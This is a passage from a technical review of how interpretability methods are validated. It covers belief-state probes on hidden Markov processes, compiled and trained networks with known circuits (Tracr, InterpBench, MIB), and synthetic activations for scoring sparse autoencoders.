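The formula also predicts when the network needs a second set of attention weights (a "head"). When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the network has to subtract the evidence from every second letter, which one head can't do. Transformers with one head did worse on such processes, and adding a second head fixed the problem, with one head adding and the other subtracting. This is much stronger evidence about mechanism than a regression is, because a wrong theory would have been unlikely to predict how many heads the network needs. The explanation is still partial. The formula fits best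 when a state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, whereas the 2024 experiment used 0.85, and nobody has fully described the bending step.

Longer training doesn't necessarily make a network match the best possible predictor. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as the original study. Their predictions kept improving, and so did the fit between their beliefs and the Bayesian ones. He trained one more for a hundred times as long, and its fit began to worsen slightly at some point after ten million steps, then seemed to level off. One possible explanation is that a finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs and learns an approximation instead. This is a single run, but it is a reason not to treat the best possible predictor as a description of the network.

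### Several hidden processes at once

Researchers also can't deduce from the generator alone how a network represents what it has learned. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 symbols, with no indication that each symbol had five parts. A network could predict perfectly by tracking the joint state of all five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or by tracking each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained networks, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the activations, so the networks were tracking the processes separately. Larger networks, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

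The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. The observer doesn't know which symbols are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking each process separately now loses information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training, if the noise was strong enough. So for part of their training, these networks used a representation that the best predictor would not use.

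Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues extended the idea in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) to processes that influence each other, such as two agents that each react to what the other just did. Regressions recovered the beliefs about each agent almost perfectly, with R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers overwrote the belief about one agent, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those correct for the new belief, though this steering did not work for some other processes. They also proved that any joint stream of two variables can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so finding two neat sets of beliefs in a network doesn't prove that two agents produced the data.

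### What a probe finds without training

Belief probes need the random-network control too. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) ran it with two-layer transformers on processes whose four hidden states were easy, fairly hard or very hard to infer from the symbols. The errors below are KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another and are zero when the two are identical.

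| Error in recovering | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, from the trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.00294 |
| Beliefs, from an untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.00293 |
| Beliefs, from the last four symbols | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.00040 |
| Transition probabilities, from the trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition probabilities, from an untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |

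The belief probe did about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, and better still on a plain list of the last four symbols. This is possibly because a belief depends mostly on recent symbols, and even an untrained transformer passes some of that information along. Piotrowski and colleagues' formula is a weighted sum over recent symbols.

For the transition probabilities, X sorted the activations into four groups, matched the groups to the hidden states, and counted how often the network moved from one group to another. The medium case was the only one where training clearly helped. He also swapped activations between strings. In the easy case, swapping between groups changed the predictions much more than swapping within a group (a difference of 0.227). The difference fell to 0.072 in the medium case and 0.002 in the hard one.

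The comparison is less damaging to the earlier work than it looks, because these networks were barely trained. With 1,200 training strings, batches of 256 and at most 30 passes through the data, each network had at most about 150 updates, compared with a million in the 2024 study. Training stopped once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats of the best possible (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). In the hard case, the published probabilities imply that even an observer who could see the hidden state would beat a table of symbol frequencies by only about 0.019 nats, so a network could reach that threshold without learning anything about hidden states. The result in the untrained networks still holds, and any test of a belief probe should include the four-symbol baseline as well as a random network.

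The same questions come up in larger models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 symbols from hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models could infer the process only from the prompt. Depending on the model and process, the best layer's activations predicted the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

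The models' predictions were less impressive. Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that sees only the last three to five symbols. Accuracy alone therefore can't rule out that the model uses only recent symbols, so the researchers looked for more direct evidence. On two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the next-symbol probabilities could account for. In Mess3 they didn't, as expected, because beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are equivalent there. When the researchers then overwrote the belief at the last ten positions, the model's predictions shifted towards those the new belief implies. Writing in an unrelated belief didn't have this effect.

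Two doubts remain. Activations from sequences with no long-range structure also gave surprisingly high scores on most of the processes. And Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that changing a belief usually changes the next-symbol probabilities too, so the interventions don't show that the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

### One task, several computations

Belief states are a favourable case because the theory specifies what a good predictor has to track. On other tasks, researchers expected networks to use a particular algorithm but found that the networks didn't need it.

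The string of brackets "[()]" is balanced, and "([)]" is not. The textbook method for tracking brackets keeps a list of the open ones and crosses off the latest whenever one closes. A transformer that used this method would attend, at each point, to the last bracket still open. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings with two types of bracket, nested at most four deep, in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. All of the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns looked nothing like those the textbook method would produce. The patterns also depended on the random starting weights. On one test string, the average difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on the design, while random patterns would differ by 2.85.

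The researchers explain why mathematically. Once a bracket has closed, the pair no longer affects what can come next, so a network can add something to a running total for the opening bracket and subtract the same amount for its partner. In "[()[", the round brackets cancel, leaving the two square ones, and the network only has to pick the deeper one. Equal attention to every position is enough for this. When the researchers fixed the attention to be equal everywhere, the networks still scored above 99%. They also proved that transformers that do different things can share an identical weight matrix.

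The title overstates the result, though. The attempt to infer the algorithm from a single attention pattern failed, but the cancellation is a good explanation. It was also useful, because networks whose pairs cancelled better did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length.

Something similar happened with modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Researchers had found that small networks place each number on a circle and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks often use another method, which averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 on the clock. On a single circle, this method fails for opposite numbers, such as 8 and 2, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A network can solve this by using several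 circles with the numbers arranged differently on each. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could abruptly change which method it used, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the averaging method in parallel.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that the two methods are versions of the same method. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In one network that adds modulo 59, for example, a neuron that responds to a number also responds to the numbers four above and four below it. Together, groups with different intervals leave only one answer, much as the remainders from several divisions can identify a number. If this is right, whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail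 the description includes.

### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify activations before they interpret them, for example by keeping only the directions that vary most. They usually then check whether the network still gives the same answers when it uses the simplified version. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran this check in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using transformers trained on balanced brackets and on a code-completion task. The simplified models matched the originals well on data like the training data and less well on new kinds of input. When the two disagreed on new inputs, sometimes the original was correct and sometimes the simplified model was.

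How much a network's activations vary along a direction is a poor guide to how much the network needs that direction. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. A designer can catch errors like this by testing the simplified network on strings that are longer or more deeply nested than any in training.

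### Thousands of valid explanations

Interventions left only one valid circuit in the earlier example of a network with two redundant parts, but they don't always narrow the candidates to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list and test every possible explanation.

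They first searched for circuits and found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Next they started from an algorithm instead and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, which were "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These matches had passed an intervention test, in which changing the neurons has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.

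As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. XOR constrains an explanation very little because it has only four possible inputs, and richer tasks may constrain it more. But in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

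One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view, using the example of a popular method for locating algorithms in networks. Critics had warned that the method could activate pathways that a network normally leaves dormant, so that its explanations would misrepresent what the network does. Defenders replied in part that the explanations still let researchers predict and control the network.

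This is a reasonable answer if the purpose is stated precisely. In the earlier example, the network either counts 1s or updates a belief. If we copy its activations after three 1s into another string, both explanations predict the same result, so they are equivalent for that purpose. But if we find the stored number after six 1s and halve it, the predictions differ. If the number is a count, 6 becomes 3, and the probability of a 0 should be 3/8, or about 0.38. If it is a belief, 6/7 becomes 3/7, and the probability should be 3/14, or about 0.21. Someone who wants to edit the network therefore needs to know which explanation is right, while someone who only wants to predict its output doesn't.

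Alignment tools are usually meant to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody has tested. Two explanations that give the same predictions on all the available data may give different ones in those situations. This makes it hardest to establish that the explanations are "equivalent for our purposes" in the cases that matter most.

### Scoring tools against a grammar

Despite this gap, researchers do use grammars as the answer key for interpretability tools. Feature attribution, for example, scores how much each input symbol contributed to a network's answer. That can miss a rule about pairs. Suppose a string is correct when its first and last letters match, and each letter is equally likely to be a or b. Either letter alone leaves the chance of a correct string at 1/2, so neither seems to matter. Interaction methods compare the effect of both letters with their separate effects:

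interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(last only) + f(neither) = 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½

where f is the network's estimate that the string is correct. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, evaluates methods of this kind on formal languages before applying them to English sentences. That is a sensible order, because a grammar fixes which symbols depend on each other.

Results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are less encouraging. X trained one on his networks' activations to test whether it made the hidden states' transitions easier to recover, but the error rose from 0.114 to 0.117 in the easy case, from 0.221 to 0.258 in the medium case and from 0.360 to 0.416 in the hard one. He tested only one small SAE, with one group of settings and two passes through the data, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general. More fundamentally, SAEs may be poorly suited to representing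 beliefs, because they assume that only a few features are active at a time, while a belief can lie anywhere in a triangle and all three of its probabilities usually matter.

A grammar is still an imperfect answer key for tools that describe a network. Test items on which the rule and its shortcuts give different answers can show that a network learned the wrong rule, but not that it computes the right rule in an unexpected way. To score a tool's account of the mechanism itself, a designer has to choose the circuit first and then build a network that implements it.

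## Networks built to contain a known circuit

A designer can build a network with a known circuit by writing its weights directly, or by training it in a way that forces it to follow a chosen program. Writing the weights makes the ground truth certain, while training leaves some doubt about it but produces a more natural network.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs written in RASP into transformer weights. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP in 2021 to match the operations a transformer can perform. Some RASP instructions change the value at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do, and others collect values from several positions, as its attention heads do.

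One example program calculates, at every position, the fraction of symbols so far that are x. It has three lines:

- `is_x = (tokens == "x")` gives 1 for every x and 0 for any other symbol.
- `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
- `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the 1s and 0s over the marked positions.

For the input "xacx", the values are:

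| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and computes which values each variable can take. It then translates the first line into an MLP and the other two lines into one attention head. Finally, it assigns these components to layers, gives each variable its own dimensions, and sets the weights.

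The finished network has 14 activations at each position. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Tracr's transformers always begin with an attention layer, which is unused here. The first MLP writes is_x. At the last position, the second attention layer gives each of the four symbols a weight of 1/4, so it writes (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2 to frac_prevs. The final MLP is also unused. A circuit-finding tool tested on this network should therefore return one MLP, one head and the connections between them.

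### Why compiled networks are a poor imitation

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. Every variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and a person can read a variable such as is_x directly from the activations. Trained networks don't normally keep their variables so separate. RASP uses all-or-nothing attention and gives definite answers, whereas a language model gives probabilities.

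Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing their activations into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only the compression. The fraction program still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its activations no longer matched the originals (average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The compiled network had used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a symbol, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

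They recommend treating a test on compiled networks as a minimum bar. That's sensible when a tool passes, since it may have succeeded only by exploiting the networks' tidy layout. A failure is harder to interpret because, as they also note, some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have.

### Training a network to follow a program

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which uses ordinary training to put a program into a network. The designer first pairs each variable in the program with a part of the network, such as an attention head.

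Suppose the program takes the fraction of brackets so far that are open brackets and subtracts the fraction that are close brackets. The designer has paired the open fraction with one head and the close fraction with another. One training step, looking only at the answer at the last position, goes like this:

1. Choose two inputs, a base "(()(" and a source "()))".
2. Run the program on the source and record its open fraction, which is 1/4.
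3. Run the program on the base, but replace its open fraction of 3/4 with the recorded 1/4. The base's close fraction is 1/4, so the answer is now 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.
4. Make the same swap in the network. Run it on the source, copy the activations of the head paired with the open fraction, and put them into that head while the network runs on the base.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's answer closer to 0.

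Without the swap, the answer is 1/2 for the base and −1/2 for the source. A network that only solves the task need not output 0 after the swap. A network can reliably output 0 only if the chosen head carries the open fraction and the close fraction reaches the output by another route. Training repeats these steps for each variable with many pairs of inputs. It also teaches the network to give the right answers when nothing is swapped.

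*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict the blood sugar of people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different pairings can give different results. It also states that the method guarantees the program is a correct high-level description of the network if the error on swapped runs falls to zero. But the training swaps only the paired parts, so the other parts remain free to affect the answer.

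### Penalising everything outside the circuit

For example, a designer might train a network to compute 3x + 2 and pair the whole calculation with one part. After training, that part does compute 3x + 2, but two other parts compute x and −x, and the network adds all three. The extra parts cancel, so every answer is right, even after swaps of the paired part. When x is 2, the answer is 8. Replacing the value of the part that computes x with its value for x = 5 changes the answer to 8 + 5 − 2 = 11. A tool that reports this part as important is correct about the network, but would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

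Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore added a third term to the training. It swaps a part outside the circuit and penalises the network if the answer differs from the correct one for the base. Their strict version of the method minimises

total error = (program and network disagree after a swap inside the circuit) + w × (answer is wrong after a swap outside it) + (answer is wrong with no swap)

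where w sets how much the new term counts. In the example, the swap that produced 11 would now incur a penalty.

Swapping one outside part at a time doesn't detect backups, which take over only when another part fails. For later models, the researchers swapped a random half of the outside parts at once. They also summed the three errors for a single update, as the forum post *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* had suggested.

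### The InterpBench models

InterpBench has 86 small transformers, each with one known circuit. Of these circuits, 85 come from Tracr programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from an existing collection called TracrBench. The programs' tasks include removing repeated symbols and spotting spam keywords. The remaining model does indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which the network has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Its circuit finds the name that occurs twice and then raises the probability of every name except that one.

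The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based models. Swapping a part outside the circuit changed at most 9% of their answers, and usually none. With the ordinary version of the training, swapping some of these parts had large effects.

In eight of the 16 models, the circuit seems to have only one part, since the published effects are identical for every part. These models' tasks, such as checking whether each word's length is odd or even, don't seem to require comparing positions, so a single MLP could do them. Finding one MLP is a much easier test than finding a chain of heads that depend on each other.

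The known circuit is also only as detailed as the parts swapped during training. In the indirect-object model, each step of the program corresponds to a whole layer. If one head in that layer performs the whole step, a tool that finds only that head will appear to have missed the others. In the Tracr-based models, the smallest unit is a head, but the tools identify parts of heads. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a whole head as found if a tool had found any part of it.

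### Scoring a recovered circuit

Most circuit-finding methods can score every connection, or edge, in the network by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. The cut-off score for including an edge is arbitrary, so InterpBench uses the AUROC, which covers every possible cut-off. The AUROC is the area under a curve of true positives against false positives. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge from outside it, with ties counting as half.

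Suppose a tool scores two true edges 0.9 and 0.4, and three false edges 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three false-edge scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random scores get about 0.5.

Circuits seem to be harder to find in strictly trained networks than in compiled ones. When Gupta and colleagues ran one circuit-finding method on both kinds of network, its AUROC was at least as high on the compiled network in all but five cases.

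### Which methods found the circuits

Earlier comparisons had relied on circuits found by hand, which are doubtful as ground truth. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found parts outside the accepted indirect-object circuit that had larger effects than some parts inside it. Swapping the first MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the accepted circuit omits it because the original study had not examined it.

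They compared five methods on the 16 models:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose replacement barely changes the answer.
- **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation.
- **EAP with integrated gradients** averages the gradient over several points between the original and the replacement.
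- **Subnetwork probing** learns which parts it can switch off, with a penalty for every part it keeps.
- **Edgewise subnetwork probing** does the same for connections.

ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients came out on top:

| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC has the higher score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients | 55.5% | 0.099 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 54.1% | 0.028 |
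| Subnetwork probing | 74.2% | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 91.0% | 0.00006 |

The chances come from comparing a randomly picked score from each method's results. The evidence that ACDC beats edgewise subnetwork probing is weak, because the researchers made ten such comparisons and a p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for that. There is strong evidence that ACDC beats ordinary subnetwork probing, which earlier tests on circuits found by hand could not show.

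Plain EAP's poor result may come from how these networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained them to 100% accuracy on both kinds of swap. If the output hardly responds to small changes, a method that relies on the gradient at one point will underestimate an edge's effect even when a full swap would change the answer. EAP with integrated gradients uses the gradient at several points between the original and swapped values, and it did not perform poorly.

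### How realistic the trained circuits are

More generally, forcing a network to learn a particular algorithm may change it in ways that help some tools and hurt others. If so, a tool's rank on such networks depends partly on how well it suits the training method.

Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their networks are realistic. First, for the fraction-of-x task, they compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of a naturally trained network. The KL divergence was 0.16 for the strictly trained network and 6.87 for the compiled one. Second, they ran ACDC on the networks at many cut-offs, replaced everything it rejected with average activations, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for strictly trained networks correlated at 0.80 with those for natural networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones.

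This shows that strict training clearly improves on compiling. It is weaker evidence that the networks are natural in the ways that matter, because two networks can have similar weight distributions and run different algorithms. The "natural" networks were also tiny transformers trained on the same single task, not language models. Networks trained with the ordinary version of the method looked slightly more natural on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), although Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a claim.

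Other checks by Gupta and colleagues raise some doubt about the ground truth. When they set single parts to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the circuit had large effects. In the bracket-fraction task, zeroing an outside part changed the answer 75% of the time at the median, possibly because the part adds the same constant to every answer. A swap between two inputs replaces the constant with itself, so the training never penalises it, while zeroing removes it. They say that the circuits may not be entirely true, but that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

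The fraction-of-x network is more troubling. Replacing any single part outside the circuit with its average activation had little effect, but replacing all of them together put every answer off by at least 0.05, and about 71% of answers off by more than 0.1. Correct answers range only from 0 to 1. Changing so many parts at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches, so this doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong. But keeping a proposed circuit and replacing everything else is the standard way to check circuits in natural models. The built-in circuit would have failed this check, so either the check or the circuit itself is wrong.

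### When two scoreboards disagree

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, used both kinds of test. For four natural language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, they measured faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour a circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full network's score − empty circuit's score)

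To score a circuit, the benchmark replaces the activations outside it with those from a changed version of the input, then measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer for the original input to the answer for the changed one. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full network. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a lower average is better. Mueller and colleagues also followed InterpBench's method to train one new network with a known indirect-object circuit, and scored the tools on it by AUROC. All the results below are for the indirect-object task.

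| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Swapping each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, swapped activations | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
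| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

One version of EAP with integrated gradients ranks at or near the top everywhere, but some other methods' rankings vary widely. Swapping each edge in turn measures its effect exactly and was the best method on GPT-2, but it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing edges separately can miss their joint effects. Information flow routes, which only compares what one part writes with what the next part reads, matched a leading method on the known circuit but was barely better than random on Qwen.

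The columns differ in both the network and the measure, so the table can't show which causes the disagreement. Measuring faithfulness on the known-circuit network as well would help separate the two. There is also only one such network, and random scores got 0.44 on it when they should average 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

EAP's results are a good reason not to rank tools by their InterpBench scores. EAP came last of five methods on Gupta and colleagues' 16 models, but on the new network it slightly beat one version of the integrated-gradient method meant to improve on it. It also found faithful circuits in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test because, they argue, a tool that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on the best language models. EAP's record makes that hard to accept as a general rule. I would treat a poor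 score on these networks as a reason to find out what went wrong, and in EAP's case the small gradients are a plausible cause.

Mueller and colleagues call InterpBench's tasks relatively simple, and their public leaderboard ranks circuit-finding methods on the natural models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out parts whose contribution was unstable both worked particularly well. These strategies improved faithfulness, and networks like InterpBench's, whose circuits are known, could be used to test whether they also recover more of a true circuit.

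Researchers have since used known circuits to test whether tools can explain a circuit's parts as well as find them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that earlier circuit benchmarks only check whether a tool finds the right parts, and that people still do most of the explaining. It builds on InterpBench with a test in which AI agents explain what a circuit's parts do and how they connect. Known-circuit networks suit this task because the program specifies what each part should compute. In the bracket example, "this head responds to brackets" would be true but incomplete, because the head computes the fraction of open brackets so far.

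## Synthetic activations with known features

Scoring an SAE requires a list of the features in a network's activations, which a known circuit doesn't provide. The most direct way to get such a list is to generate the activations without a network. The designer chooses the feature directions, decides which features are active in each example, and adds up the directions of the active features.

### From toy models to generated data

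This approach grew out of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to study superposition. A simple example has three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are active with a strength of 1, the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are active with a strength of 1, they cancel out and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

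Researchers who study SAEs often generate activations directly, without training even a small network. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 random directions in 50 dimensions as features. Each activation combines exactly five randomly chosen features and adds a constant to one coordinate. Raising or lowering this constant tests the effect of outliers. By default, the SAE has 100 directions and uses five at a time, matching the data.

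A world like this is good for isolating one effect but poorly suited to ranking SAE designs. Its features are equally common and unrelated to each other, and the SAE starts with the right number of directions, which nobody knows for a language model. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* because they considered such experiments too small, unrealistic and different from one another for comparing designs.

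### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

The generator uses one equation:

a = Dᵀc + b

Here a is the activation, a list of 768 numbers. D holds the 16,384 feature directions, c gives each feature's strength in this example, and b is a small constant. On average, only about 34 of the strengths are above zero. The program chooses them in five steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature from a normal distribution and activates the feature if the number is above a threshold. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature that should be active 40% of the time and 3.29 for one that should be active 0.05% of the time. The draws are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
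2. It gives each active feature a strength, which averages 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
3. It applies a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, which hold 10,880 of the features, and a feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is. A "golden retriever" feature might depend on "dog" in this way.
4. If several children of the same parent are active, it keeps one at random, because an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
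5. It makes the remaining child stronger or weaker in proportion to its parent.

Switching off children would make them rarer than intended, so the program first raises their probabilities. Suppose a parent has a probability of 0.1 and each of its four children should have a probability of 0.02. A child can be active only when its parent is, so its probability then needs to be 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2. Because the other three children can cause it to be switched off, the program multiplies this by 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, which gives 0.32. After the switching off, each child is active with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.68⁴) ÷ 4, or about 0.0197, very close to the target of 0.02.

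Feature frequencies fall from 40% to 0.05% along a Zipf curve. The weak correlations come from 25 shared random factors with a scale of 0.1, which give a typical pair of draws a correlation of about ±0.05 (0.1² × √25).

Overlap between feature directions matters more. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√768, or 0.036, so reading one feature along its own direction also picks up a little of each of the roughly 33 other active features. Together they add noise of roughly 0.036 × 4.5 × √33 = 0.93, compared with a true strength of 4 or 5.

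### Scoring directions and timing

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE learned the right directions. A matching algorithm pairs each learned direction with a different true feature, in whatever way gives the highest total similarity:

MCC = (sum of |cosine similarity| over the pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

For example, let the true features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the SAE learn (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Pairing the first learned direction with the first feature and the second with the second gives an average similarity of (1 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.8. Swapping the pairs gives (0 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.4. The MCC is the higher average, 0.8, so the second learned direction is matched with the second feature even though it is closer to the first.

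An SAE that has learned nothing still scores above zero. In the standard world, a random direction has a similarity of almost 0.15 to the nearest of the 16,384 features, so an SAE with random directions would score a little below that.

F1 measures whether a direction is active at the right times. It combines precision, the share of the direction's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches:

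F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a feature occurs in 10 examples and the matching direction is active in 12, including 9 of those 10, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is about 0.82. Accuracy is misleading for rare features because a direction that is never active is 99.95% accurate on a feature that occurs in 0.05% of examples, even though it never detects the feature and its F1 is 0.

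The benchmark's F1 score compares each SAE direction with the feature it most resembles, then averages over directions. Two directions can match the same feature, so an SAE could score well while missing many features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also count how many different features the directions match.

### What the SAEs recovered

They trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 directions, on 200 million activations:

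- The standard design adds a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active directions.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a batch of examples, so that the average number per example meets a target.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each direction and ignores weaker activations.
- Matryoshka requires its first 128 directions to reconstruct the input on their own, then its first 512, its first 2,048 and finally all 4,096. This pushes general concepts into the early directions.
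- Matching Pursuit picks the direction that best fits the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the best MCC, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit reconstructed them best but had poor F1 and MCC. For every design, letting more directions be active at once raised recall and lowered precision.

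Supervised probes did much better than the SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a probe on labelled activations for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the probes' average F1 was 0.974. So the activations did contain the information the SAEs missed, and a linear probe could extract it. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because each had a cut-off chosen to maximise its F1, while an SAE direction counts as active whenever its strength is above zero.

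Recovery rates like these depend heavily on the synthetic world and the measure. Most of the SAEs that Chanin later trained on this benchmark had MCCs between 0.56 and 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues reported much lower recovery rates, but they used different artificial data and counted the features found instead of averaging similarity, so neither result gives a general success rate for SAEs.

### Matching Pursuit and overlapping features

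Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap by putting the same features into 256 to 1,536 dimensions. With fewer dimensions and more overlap, every design reconstructed the activations less well except Matching Pursuit, which reconstructed them better even though its F1 and MCC fell. They concluded that Matching Pursuit uses chance overlaps to reduce its error without learning the features.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that after several steps, the remainder of an activation comes from a feature the SAE never learned. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 to this remainder, and subtracting its contribution removes almost 2% of the remainder's squared length. In 256 dimensions, the highest similarity is about 0.23 and the reduction is about 5%. Each extra step therefore improves the reconstruction by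 adding an irrelevant feature, and the improvement is larger when features overlap more.

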